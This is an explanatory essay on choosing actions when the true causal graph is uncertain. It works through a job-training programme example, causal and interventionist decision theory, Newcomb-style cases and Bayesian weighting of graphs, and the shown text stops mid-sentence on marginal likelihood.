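# Deciding what to do when the causal graph is uncertain

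## How the best action can depend on which causal graph is true

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, such as how expanding a government training scheme would affect employment or how changing a hospital's standard drug would affect recovery rates. Most of its methods start from a causal graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly causes another. The graph has no cycles, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so it is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. With the right graph and enough data, an agent (the decision-maker) can often work out what each available action would achieve and then take the best one.

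Agents can rarely be sure of a single graph. Experts can draw one, but Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* that even experts are unlikely to be highly confident in one complete graph, and are more inclined to argue over particular arrows. Alternatively, a causal discovery algorithm can infer the graph from data. Such algorithms rely on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and many of them return a collection of graphs instead of one.

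Analysts commonly settle on one graph even when they are unsure which is true. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) describes an algorithm that favours one graph with 60% confidence. Conventional analysis then treats that graph as certain and ignores the remaining 40%. This doesn't change which action looks best if all the plausible graphs favour the same one. But two graphs that fit the data equally well can favour opposite actions, and then collecting more of the same data won't reveal a wrong choice.

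### Observing a variable and setting it

A graph is causal because we use it to predict the effects of interventions. An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. It cuts X off from its usual causes and leaves all the other mechanisms as they were. On the diagram, the analyst deletes every arrow that points into X and keeps the rest. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) call this surgery on the graph in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook.

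Ice cream sales, for example, rise and fall with violent crime because hot weather raises both. High sales on a given day are therefore a reason to expect more crime that day, but shutting every ice cream shop would only delete the arrow from temperature to sales and leave the crime rate unchanged.

P(Y | X=x) is the distribution of Y among people with X=x. P(Y | do(X=x)) is the distribution of Y that would result if X were set to x for everyone. An analyst can estimate P(Y | X=x) from the data alone, but estimating P(Y | do(X=x)) also requires a causal graph, because the analyst has to know which arrows to delete.

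Pearl (2009) gives the general reason in *Causal inference in statistics*. A probability distribution does not determine how it would change if outside conditions changed, so someone has to supply that information as an assumption. Bareinboim and colleagues (2021) prove a formal version of this point in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They arrange questions in layers, with those about what one would observe at the bottom and those about what one would bring about by intervening above them. Roughly, the theorem is that data from one layer virtually always leave the questions on higher layers open.

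### A job-training programme

Kaptein's leading example is a government agency that must decide whether to expand a job-training programme. People who train find work more often than people who don't. Suppose, to put invented figures on it, that half of those eligible choose to train (X=1), and that 70% of the people who train find work (Y=1), against 30% of the people who do not. Out of every 100 people, the agency then sees this:

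| | Find work | Do not find work |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 35 | 15 |
| Do not train | 15 | 35 |

Graph A is X → Y. Training improves people's chances, and the gap between 70% and 30% is the size of the improvement.

Graph B is Y → X. Good prospects lead people to train, but training has no effect on employment. Kaptein suggests that people with good prospects may be more motivated to invest in their skills, or that employers may encourage training among workers they regard as promising.

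In graph C, X and Y have a hidden common cause U, an unmeasured variable such as motivation. There may also be an arrow from X to Y.

Graph B's arrow from finding work to training makes sense if Y is already settled before the course begins, as when an employer picks its future staff and then sends them to train. Otherwise, the arrow seems to run backwards in time. On a looser reading of "good prospects", the prospects are a common cause of training and of work, and the right diagram is graph C with no arrow from X to Y. The difference matters little to the agency, because on either reading training more people does not increase employment.

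Graphs A and B fit the table equally well. Under A, the process starts with who trains and then moves to who finds work, so the share of people who do both is P(X=1) × P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Under B, it starts with who finds work. Half of the people do, and 70% of them (35 of 50) have trained, so the share is P(Y=1) × P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The other three cells also agree. Both graphs would still fit if the figures were less symmetric. Ni (2026) explains in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that an analyst can reproduce any table of two categorical variables in either direction, as long as nothing restricts the form of the mechanisms. Such restrictions can sometimes reveal the direction, but Ni warns that some of them stop being informative when a variable has only two values, as both do here.

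Statisticians say that A and B belong to the same equivalence class, which is the set of all causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. With only two variables in play this is a trivial match: neither graph implies any independence at all. A third variable gives the idea more content. Let Z be a measured skill, and take three graphs that *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) uses as its illustration:

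X → Z → Y, X ← Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y.

All three graphs imply only that X and Y are independent given Z, so no set of independence tests can distinguish them. But training affects employment only under X → Z → Y. If both arrows pointed into Z instead (X → Z ← Y), X and Y would be independent, but would become dependent once the analyst conditioned on Z. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) reproduces the general theorem that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures, which are places where arrows from two unlinked variables point into the same third variable.

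### What each option is worth

Suppose a job is worth 100 to the agency and training costs 15 per trainee. The agency can train everyone, train no one, or leave people to choose as they do now. Actions are usually compared by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability if the agent takes the action. Here, the expected utility per person is 100 times the share of people who would find work, minus 15 times the share who would train.

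Under graph A, no arrow points into X, so the surgery deletes nothing and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) equals P(Y=1 | X=1). Training everyone gives 100 × 0.7 − 15 = 55 per person, and training no one gives 100 × 0.3 = 30. Under graph B, the surgery deletes the arrow from Y to X. Employment stays at 50% whether or not the agency trains people, so training everyone gives 50 − 15 = 35 and training no one gives 50.

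| Option | Graph A | Graph B | Graph C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | 55 | 35 | open |
| Train no one | 30 | 50 | open |
| Leave people to choose | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

The best option under A is the worst under B, and vice versa. Kaptein models decisions of this type by giving each treatment a cost and its benefit a weight, so the comparison depends on the average treatment effect, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)). For the agency, training everyone beats training no one if the effect exceeds 0.15, that is, if the programme raises the employment rate by more than 15 percentage points. The effect is 40 points under A and zero under B, so the threshold falls between them. At some other costs, the agency could choose well without knowing which graph is true. At a cost of 45 per trainee, training no one is best under both graphs. If training were free, training everyone would be best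 under A and would lose nothing under B.

Leaving people to choose is worth 42.5 under every graph, since half of the people find work and half train (50 − 7.5). The agency can calculate this with ordinary statistics from the shares it has already observed, because it is not proposing to change anything. Pearl notes that this use of statistics assumes conditions remain the same. A recession, or a different sort of person enrolling next year, could make 42.5 wrong under all three graphs, A, B and C.

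The other two options also assume that the intervention has no side effects. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out that this assumption is tacit in the do-notation. In their example, forcing a patient to take a drug against religious objections may not affect recovery in the way that merely assigning it would. Similarly, people whom the agency compels to train may learn less than volunteers. And if vacancies are scarce, training everyone could leave trained people competing for the same jobs. Graph A as drawn above includes neither possibility, so the figure of 55 depends on ruling them out as well as on the direction of an arrow.

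The difference between A and B is easier to see if the graphs include the agency's policy. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) surveys the several meanings given to these diagrams and suggests that the cleanest version has extra nodes for interventions. Here, we can add a node F for the policy, with one setting for each of the agency's three options, and an arrow from F to X. Graph A becomes F → X → Y, so changing the policy affects employment through training. Graph B becomes F → X ← Y, where employment is independent of policy. The two graphs are no longer equivalent, and data in which F varied would distinguish them. An experiment can produce such data, but the agency's own records come from a single setting of F, "leave people to choose".

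### A common cause that nobody measured

Graph C raises a different difficulty. If the agency could measure motivation, it could use what Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call the adjustment formula:

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ P(Y=1 | X=x, U=u) × P(U=u), with the sum running over the values u of U.

In words, this is the average of the employment rates at X=x among motivated and unmotivated people, weighted by each group's share of the whole population. The raw comparison uses the wrong weights, because motivated people are over-represented among those who train.

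Suppose half of the people are motivated, and that 90% of the motivated and 10% of the others train. The table is then consistent with at least two different effects of training. In the first case, training has no effect, and 75% of the motivated and 25% of the others find work whether or not they train. The employment rate is then 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70% among those who train and 30% among those who don't, as in the table. In the second case, training raises everyone's chance of finding work by 20 percentage points. Motivated people find work 72.5% of the time with training and 52.5% without it, and the others 47.5% and 27.5%. The employment rate is again 0.9 × 72.5% + 0.1 × 47.5% = 70% among those who train and 30% among those who don't.

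So the agency could be certain that graph C holds and still not know what to do. If training has no effect, each option has the same value as under B. If training adds 20 points, the adjustment formula gives 60% employment when everyone trains and 40% when no one does, and training everyone is worth 45, compared with 40 for training no one. An effect is identified if its value follows from the observed distribution and the stated assumptions. The effect of training is identified under A and B but not under C, where the data only narrow it to a range from 30 points of harm to 70 points of benefit.

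Measuring the third variable does not always settle the choice, because the direction of its arrows may also be uncertain. In an example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, a drug looks harmful in the raw figures, but after adjustment for gender, recovery would be 83.2% if everyone took the drug and 78.2% if no one did. Adjusting is correct here because gender may influence who takes the drug, and the drug does not influence gender. If the same figures were instead split by blood pressure measured at the end of the study, the arrow would run from the drug to blood pressure, so adjusting would be a mistake and the raw comparison would be correct. An analyst who had the figures but did not know which variable they were split by could not tell whether to prescribe the drug.

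### Three kinds of uncertainty

The simplest kind of uncertainty is about how strong an effect is within a given graph. Suppose graph A holds and the agency has records on 200 people, half of whom received training. The estimated effect is 40 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27 to 53. With 20,000 people, the interval shrinks to within about 1.3 points of the estimate. More data of the same kind reduces this uncertainty, but even the smaller sample gives an interval entirely above the 15-point threshold.

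More data may not resolve doubt about which graph is true. Ni writes that a larger sample improves knowledge of the observed distribution but cannot by itself distinguish between explanations that generate the same distribution. Similarly, Pearl writes that in Bayesian analysis, where the analyst updates prior probabilities using data, the influence of priors about a parameter's size tends to fade as the sample grows, but the influence of prior causal assumptions remains substantial at any sample size.

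Uncertainty about the graph can also be much larger than uncertainty about the effect within each graph. Ni gives the standard formula, in which the total variance of an effect is the average variance within each graph plus the variance between the graphs' mean effects. If, for illustration, A and B are equally probable and the sample is still 200, the variance between the graphs is 0.04, since the effects of 0.4 and 0 each lie 0.2 from the average. The average variance within the graphs is about 0.002, so around 95% of the total variance comes from uncertainty about the graph. An analysis that reported only the interval of 27 to 53 would omit that part.

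The remaining kind is the one in graph C, where the effect stays undetermined even with a known graph and an unlimited sample. In practice it is mixed with sampling error, so an agent who sees a wide range of possible effects may not know whether to keep collecting records. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, offer a way to separate the two when the analyst already has the graph. They start with a confidence set, a collection of distributions that contains the true one with high probability. Each distribution has its own range of compatible effects. More observations will probably never rule out the values that lie in every range, but they might rule out values that lie in only some. If the values common to all the ranges fall on both sides of the threshold for switching from one action to another, then with high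 probability the decision would stay ambiguous even with unlimited observational data. In that case, Rahman and colleagues advise measuring more variables or running a trial.

For the agency under graph C, the common part based on 200 records is roughly −24 to +64 points, and the dividing line of 15 is well inside that range. Surveying another 20,000 people would waste money if C is true, and it would not help decide between A and B either.

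### From a set of graphs to a choice

The agent first lists the graphs it still takes seriously. If it omits one, none of the later steps will restore it. The agent then gives each graph a probability, if it can. The agency cannot use its table to tell whether A or B is more probable, so any preference must come from background knowledge or from assumptions about mechanisms. Kaptein reports that there is not yet a practical method that works well for estimating these probabilities when the treatment is a simple yes or no.

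Next, the agent predicts what each option would achieve under each graph, giving a single value where the effect is identified and a range where it isn't. These predictions alone don't determine the choice. An agency that is fairly confident of A will train everyone, but one that worries more about paying for useless courses may prefer the 42.5 it can count on without knowing the graph. The agency could also first assign training at random to a few hundred people. This would let it estimate the average effect under any of the three graphs, but it would have to pay for the trial and wait months for the results.

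## What an option is worth to an agent unsure of the graph

The job-training agency can work out what each option is worth under each graph, but it needs a single value for each option to choose between them. One way to get that value is to average the option's values across the graphs, weighting each by the agency's credence in that graph (the probability the agency gives it). Causal decision theory, which holds that an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about and ignore what it is merely a sign of, supports this procedure. But the argument for averaging depends on several assumptions about the agent, which an agent unsure of the graph may have trouble meeting.

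### From dependency hypotheses to graphs

The philosopher David Lewis set out a well-known version of causal decision theory in 1981. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, explains that Lewis's agent spreads its credence over dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what it does now. It gives the chances of everything outside the agent's control, and the difference that each act would make to the chances of everything else. If C(K) is the agent's credence in hypothesis K, and V(A, K) is the value of doing A when K is true, the value of an act is

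U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(A, K), with the sum running over the hypotheses K.

The weights C(K) are the same for every act because, Lewis argues, no act can influence which dependency hypothesis is true. Any such influence would be one more way in which things depend on what the agent does, so a complete hypothesis would already include it.

So Lewis's agent doesn't have to know the causal structure of the world, but it must consider enormously detailed hypotheses. James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, complained that people cannot do this, let alone give each hypothesis a probability. Lewis suggested using less specific hypotheses in the form of conditionals, such as "if I smoked, I would get cancer". Stern doubts that this helps, since people who think their genes are irrelevant to a choice think so because they can't change their genes, and they reach that conclusion without any theory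 of conditionals.

Stern uses causal graphs in place of dependency hypotheses. Each of Stern's causal hypotheses pairs a graph over some set of variables with a distribution (or set of distributions) of objective chances over the same variables. The pair must satisfy the Causal Markov Condition, which requires every variable to be probabilistically independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its non-descendants are the variables not downstream of it. In X → Z → Y, Z is Y's only parent, so X and Y are independent given Z.

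The value of an act is then

U(a) = Σ C(K) × V(do(A=a), K).

Stern (2017) calls this interventionist decision theory and presents it as an answer to Joyce, because a graph can be true while leaving most of the world out. If a gene causes cancer by changing people's diet, a graph with an arrow straight from the gene to cancer omits diet but is still true. The agent can therefore consider only the few variables that matter to its decision.

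Several hypotheses can share a graph but assign different chances, as the two versions of the agency's graph C do. Both versions fitted the agency's table, but training has no effect in one and adds 20 points to everyone's chance of work in the other. Suppose the agency has a credence of 0.4 in graph A, 0.2 in graph B and 0.2 in each version of C. Training everyone is worth 0.4 × 55 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.2 × 45 = 45, and training no one is worth 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 40. Leaving people to choose is worth 42.5 as before, so the agency should train everyone.

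### The smoking case

Stern's test case is based on a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher considered in 1959 but did not endorse. Under this hypothesis, a gene causes people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The graph is S ← G → L, where S is smoking, G the gene and L lung cancer. A woman who would enjoy smoking learns from an oracle that this graph is true and must decide whether to smoke.

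Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the population carries the gene. Among carriers, 80% smoke and 20% get cancer; among everyone else, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. So 17% of smokers and 8% of non-smokers get cancer. Suppose also that cancer has a utility of −100 for her and smoking has a utility of 5.

Evidential decision theory, the main rival to causal decision theory, values an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Smoking scores 5 − 17 = −12 and abstaining scores −8, so she should abstain. Under Stern's formula, the act is do(S=s), which deletes the arrow from the gene to smoking. Her risk of cancer is then 12.5% whatever she does, so smoking is worth −7.5, abstaining is worth −12.5, and she should smoke. Her credences about how common or dangerous the gene is don't affect this choice, because smoking scores 5 higher under every hypothesis in which it doesn't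 cause cancer.

Without the oracle, she would presumably give some credence, q, to the graph S → L, in which smoking causes the whole difference between 8% and 17%. Under that graph, smoking is worth −12 and abstaining −8. Evidential decision theory gave the same figures, because observing and intervening agree when smoking and cancer have no common cause. The overall advantage of smoking is 5 × (1 − q) − 4q, or 5 − 9q, so she should smoke if q is below 5/9, about 56%, and abstain if it is above. If cancer had a utility of −500 instead of −100, she should abstain once q passed 1/9. So a person who thinks Fisher was probably right may still have good reason not to smoke, because smoking might cause cancer and not because it is a sign of bad genes.

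### Probabilities of probabilities

C(K) is the probability of a hypothesis that itself contains probabilities. That looks odd if all of them are the agent's own degrees of belief, because people are not usually unsure what they believe. Stern replies that the probabilities inside K are objective chances, which an agent can be unsure about. *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals* gives the simple example of a coin whose chance of landing heads may be one half, one or zero. Someone who gives each possibility a credence of one third should expect heads with probability ½ × ⅓ + 1 × ⅓ + 0 × ⅓ = ½.

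This reply raises its own problem, because a distribution over all the variables might include the probability of the agent's own decision. A woman who knows there is a 45% chance that she will decide to smoke tonight may seem to have nothing left to deliberate about. Stern suggests two solutions. If the variables include her smoking but not her decision, the 45% is only the chance that she smokes if she makes no decision. Alternatively, a causal hypothesis can contain a set of distributions that assign different probabilities to her decision, so she never has to settle on one.

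The distinction between chances and credences also explains why the weights have to stay fixed from act to act. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, who proposed treating acts as interventions in 1994, had the agent condition on its intervention as it would on any other evidence. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* develops a point of Stern's into a numerical counterexample. Let I=1 be an intervention and O=1 an outcome that it does not affect. The agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. I=1 and O=1 are independent on both, and each has a chance of 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second.

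The agent's credence in O=1 is 0.5. But the intervention is much more likely on the first hypothesis, so conditioning on intervening raises the agent's credence in that hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. Its credence in O=1 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent wants O=1, it seems to have a reason to intervene, even though it is certain that intervening makes no difference to O. This can't happen with Stern's formula, because the agent calculates the value of intervening under each hypothesis, then averages those values using its original credences of 0.5.

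### Common causes the agent has left out

The Causal Markov Condition is plausible only for a causally sufficient set of variables, one that includes every common cause of any two of its members. A graph of ice cream sales and violent crime that left out the weather would either include a causal arrow that doesn't exist or wrongly imply that the two are independent.

Agents can rarely know that they have included every common cause. Stern concedes this, but he thinks an ideally rational agent would include every variable it suspects of being a common cause and divide its credence between graphs in which the suspicion is correct and graphs in which it is not. The agency can include motivation in this way even though it cannot measure it. Stern adds that an agent may sometimes have to ignore common causes because attending to all of them is too demanding, and he leaves open exactly how far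 the condition could be relaxed.

This handles only suspected common causes. An agency that had never thought of motivation would split all its credence between A and B and would still get a definite answer from the formula.

### When a choice is not an intervention

The formula gives the value of do(A=a), so using it means assuming that the agent's decision is an intervention, independent of the other causes of A. In the smoking case, the assumption is that the gene may influence who smokes in general but doesn't influence the woman's decision.

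Meek and Glymour thought that the whole dispute between causal and evidential decision theory depended on this assumption. Their example was Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 95% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise. If the player's decision is an intervention, it is independent of the prediction, so taking both boxes gains $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the closed box contains. If the decision has the same causes as the prediction, taking one box is worth $950,000 on average and taking both is worth $51,000.

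Stern (2019) argues in *Decision and Intervention* that agents can reasonably be unsure which situation they are in. In one of his variations on Newcomb's problem, ten players out of a hundred have temporarily acquired a will that nothing else determines, and none of the ten knows it. Each player should then be 10% confident that her decision is an intervention. The obvious rule is to calculate each option's value once assuming she is intervening and once assuming she isn't, then average the two, weighted by her confidence in each. By this rule, a player facing the 95% accurate predictor should take both boxes only if she is more than 899/900 certain that she is intervening.

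Stern thinks this rule is too crude, because a decision can fail to be an intervention in more than one way. Moriah wants yellowish skin for a Halloween costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. An obsession with Halloween leads children to colour their skin and their classmates to shun them. Moriah knows her iron levels don't influence her decision, but she suspects that an obsession might. Under the simple average, she should worry about both fatigue and being shunned, since yellowish skin is a sign of both.

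He fixes this by valuing the agent's intention and dropping the do-operator: U(a) = Σ C(K) × V(I=a, K), where I=a means that the agent intends to do a. Each causal hypothesis K now includes the causes of the intention, so Moriah can give weight to the hypothesis that her obsession causes her decision and none to the hypothesis that iron deficiency does.

The revised theory has an awkward consequence in the smoking case. Suppose the woman is again certain of Fisher's graph, but the gene may influence decisions to smoke just as it influences smoking in general. Smoking is better by 5 if her decision is an intervention and worse by 4 if it isn't, so under the theory she should smoke only if she is more than 4/9 confident that it is an intervention. Most philosophers think she should smoke regardless. Stern accepts the disagreement, arguing that if the gene influences her decision, deciding to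 smoke is associated with a higher chance of cancer.

Defenders of the original formula can answer that a decision under the gene's influence isn't a genuine choice, and that rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. Stern responds that the agent still has something to decide as long as she doesn't know what she will do and believes she will do whatever she decides. He has since become more sympathetic to the defenders' view. In *The Chances of Choices*, he explores the view that a choice is genuine only if the chances just beforehand don't favour any of the options. He finds this view attractive because of the problems it would solve, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is true.

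Schwarz objects to interventions more generally. If earlier causes fully determine what an agent does, nothing is left to serve as an intervention, yet a robot in that position still faces decisions. Even when earlier causes leave something undetermined, the remaining influence may be one the agent can't control. For example, random electrical fluctuations in a person's muscles could make her take one box, independently of her character and the prediction, and these would count as an intervention in the technical sense. Schwarz first proposed keeping Stern's weighted sum and dropping the interventions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would then divide its credence between one causal model in which the closed box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty, and taking both boxes is better in each.

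After talking with Stern, Schwarz concluded in *IDT again* that this doesn't work so easily. If the box is certain to be full, its contents no longer vary with the prediction, so the arrow from the prediction to the contents is idle. Causal modellers normally rule out idle arrows (the Minimality Condition). The agent is then back to a single model in which its decision and the prediction have a common cause. Schwarz now suspects that every version of the theory will sometimes lead agents to act on correlations they know to be spurious.

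Suppose governments tend to expand training when they expect the economy to recover. Employment will then rise after an expansion even if the training does nothing, and the decision to expand will not be an intervention. But the agency can see its own economic forecast. If the forecast is the only link between its decision and employment besides the training itself, the agency can add the forecast to the graph and compare options with the forecast held fixed. The philosophical cases are harder because the agent can't observe what is influencing it.

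### What an action has to be like

An action can also fail to be an intervention because of what it affects. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* defines an atomic intervention on a variable as a decision that acts on it directly and whose only settings are one that leaves the variable alone and one for each value the decision can force on it. The paper notes that whether a decision qualifies depends on the causal relations in each case. In one of its examples, a physician can pay a patient to take a treatment. If the money also let the patient eat better, the payment would do more than set the treatment.

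An agent unsure of the graph faces a circular problem, because it needs a causal model to know whether its action affects other variables only through X, and the causal model is what it is unsure about. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, try to avoid this by starting from a set of elementary actions and defining the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism at only one node. Without such a definition, the agent must treat the question as part of its uncertainty and include some hypotheses in which the action reaches the outcome by a route other than X. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) makes the related point that an intervention in a model is a mathematical operation, and the modeller has to specify which real action it represents.

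Choosing an option doesn't strictly require interventions at all. According to *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), an agent only needs to know the distribution of outcomes that would follow each available action. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, start from models that contain just this information, and ask what else an agent must assume before it may treat its actions as interventions in a causal graph. They look at several assumptions and find that three of them together can be enough:

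- Precedent: others have already done what the agent is considering, and the data record what happened.
- Independence of causal mechanisms: the process that settles the cause carries no information about the process by which the cause produces its effect.
- An observed conditional independence: the data contain a pair of variables that are independent given some others.

The agency does not meet at least one condition. People have trained before, but nobody has yet made everyone train, so the precedent is only partial. The agency's table has just two variables, which are plainly dependent, so it contains no independence. To use this justification, the agency would have to measure something else about the people in its records.

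### Evidence about the outcome of one's own choice

Even when an action is an intervention, it can be misleading evidence if the agent already knows something about its effects. Stern calls such choices exotic in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. In an example from *The Chances of Choices*, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Both smoking during pregnancy and a dangerous genetic condition can cause low birthweight. Underweight babies do better if the mother smoked, because smoking explains the low weight, which makes the genetic condition less likely. The woman would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she start smoking for the baby's sake?

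Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, and that a baby is underweight if it has the condition or its mother smokes, and not otherwise. Then 10% of the underweight babies of smokers have the condition, compared with all of the underweight babies of non-smokers. The figures would be the same if researchers had randomly chosen which mothers smoked. Treating the choice to smoke as an intervention makes it independent of the baby's genes only if nobody has observed a common effect of the two, and the oracle has revealed one, the baby's low weight. Yet smoking can't change the baby's genes, so a causal decision theorist should say that it does nothing to protect the baby from the condition.

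Causal decision theorists don't all agree about exotic choices. In another of Stern's cases, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and the oracle announces that the agent's lungs will blacken. On Lewis's theory, the damage is settled and she may as well smoke. On some other versions, she has a reason to abstain, because smoking would still have raised her chance of cancer. Stern proposes a new way for agents to update on this kind of evidence. He argues that the proposal is principled only if one replaces the usual idea of a choice as an intervention with an alternative he calls Ramseyan, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

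Forecasts are more common than oracles. If a reliable forecast of next year's employment already allowed for the agency's likely decision, it would give the agency evidence about the outcome of its choice. The agency would then do better to value its options without the forecast than to put the forecast into the formula and treat its choice as independent of everything else.

### Credences without exact values

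Stern's formula separates the agent's credences from the chances in each hypothesis. Another approach treats the causal network itself as a description of what one agent believes. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) gives this idea some support by showing that an observer can identify a person's causal judgments from her preferences between interventions. *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences* (Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu, 2019) examines a version in which the graph is the causal structure the agent believes in and the probabilities are suppositional credences, meaning how likely the agent thinks each outcome is on the supposition that someone carries out a given intervention. Supposing in this sense differs from learning. Gebharter (2026) notes that a person who supposes something as if she had just learned it may also revise her beliefs about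 its causes.

The same difficulty underlies Schwarz's example, in which the agent is certain that I and O are causally unrelated. If its credences satisfied the Causal Markov Condition, I and O would be independent, and its credence that both occur would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its credence is instead 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, because it averages two chance distributions, and the average violates the condition even though each distribution satisfies it. A reasonable agent can therefore have credences that don't fit the causal graph it is certain of.

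Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent's credences should be indeterminate, represented by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The Markov condition then applies to each member of the set. In the example, the set would contain the two original distributions but not their average. This departs from usual practice, since both causal and evidential decision theory normally assume precise credences, as Blackwell (2023) observes in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*. *Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models* criticizes the approach, arguing that the Markov and Minimality conditions do not carry over easily to sets of distributions, because independence can then mean several things and none of them gives a compelling basis for reading the network causally. Zhang and colleagues use one of those meanings, independence within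 every member of the set.

Their argument is less of a threat to Stern than it may seem. A referee asked them what an agent should do if it also has probabilities over the members of the set. They reply that ignoring those probabilities seems obviously unreasonable, and that averaging the members would break the Markov condition again. They have not made up their minds, but they say the right representation is presumably the set together with the probabilities over it. Stern's formula already has this two-level form, with chance distributions inside the hypotheses and credences over the hypotheses.

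The stronger reason for indeterminate credences, at least in the agency's case, is that it may have no basis for an exact C(K). Its table gives no evidence for graph A over graph B, and background knowledge might only support a credence in A anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, with the rest going to B. At 0.3, training everyone is worth 41 and training no one is worth 44. At 0.5, they are worth 45 and 40. The agency can't tell which option is better by averaging, so it needs either a rule for choosing with a set of credences or better grounds for narrowing the range.

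## Listing the candidate graphs and giving them probabilities

The agency could not choose by averaging while its credence in graph A lay anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. To narrow that range, it has to list every graph it takes seriously and work out how strongly its data and background knowledge support each one.

### How many graphs there are

Two variables allow three causal graphs: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. Three variables form three pairs with three possibilities each, which makes 27 diagrams, but two of these are cycles, so 25 causal graphs remain. Four variables allow 543 graphs, five allow 29,281 and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* that exact methods are feasible only for about twenty variables or fewer.

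Most of these graphs conflict with something the agent already knows. If it knows the complete time order of the variables, an arrow between any two of them can point only one way, and the count drops to 8 graphs on three variables and 1,024 on five. Knowing part of the order also rules out graphs. Suppose the agency had recorded whether each person lived near the training centre or far from it before the programme began. Neither training nor finding work could have affected that distance, so only 12 of the 25 graphs on distance, training and work would remain. Knowing a mechanism can remove more. If the centre had admitted people by distance alone, the graph would need an arrow from distance to training and could not have one from work to training, which would leave four graphs.

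Independence tests can narrow the list further. Suppose half of the people live near the centre, and 70% of them train, compared with 30% of those who live far away. Suppose also that 70% of people who train find work, compared with 30% of those who don't. If distance affects work only through training (distance → training → work), then 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the people nearby find work, against 42% of the others, and distance makes no further difference among people who trained. If the arrow between training and work points the other way (distance → training ← work), 50% of people find work whether they live near or far. Each of these two patterns fits just one of the 12 graphs, so a large enough data set could show which way the arrow points.

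Small samples make such tests unreliable. With 200 records, the standard error of the gap between two groups of 100 is about 7 points, so a test could easily miss a real gap of 16 points. An unmeasured common cause could also mislead the agency. If people near the centre also live near employers, their employment will be higher whatever effect training has. In any case, the agency's records contain only training and work, so A and B both stay on its list.

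### What a discovery algorithm returns

The PC algorithm is a standard way to automate these tests. It starts by joining every pair of variables with a plain line. It deletes the line between two variables if it finds that they are independent given some set of other variables. Then it uses the test results to find v-structures and draws their arrows. Finally, it adds any arrow whose reverse would create a cycle or a new v-structure. Greedy equivalence search, another standard algorithm, compares scores instead of running tests, but its output has the same form.

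That output is a diagram of an equivalence class, with an arrow wherever all the graphs in the class agree on the direction and a plain line wherever they differ. From the agency's table, PC would return X — Y, which stands for both A and B. Classes can be much larger. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) uses three benchmark networks of 8, 11 and 20 variables, whose classes contain 6, 336 and 24 graphs.

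The diagram can be wrong if the tests err or the assumptions behind it fail. PC assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes and that no two effects cancel out exactly, since a cancellation would look like an independence. Ni also points out that in a finite sample, the order in which an analyst enters the variables can change the graph PC returns. Some faster algorithms use independence tests to rule out links before searching, and the search may never recover a link that the tests wrongly ruled out.

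### From data to weights

A class diagram doesn't include probabilities. To get them, the agent can apply Bayes' rule to whole graphs. The probability that graph G is true and that data D occur is P(D | G) × P(G), and it is also P(G | D) × P(D). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(D) gives

P(G | D) = P(D | G) × P(G) / P(D).

Since P(D) is the same for every graph, P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G). P(G) is the prior, the agent's probability for the graph before seeing the data. P(G | D) is the posterior over graphs.

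The term P(D | G) is the marginal likelihood. A graph such as A doesn't predict any particular data until someone fills in its numbers, such as the chance of finding work after training. If θ stands for those numbers, then

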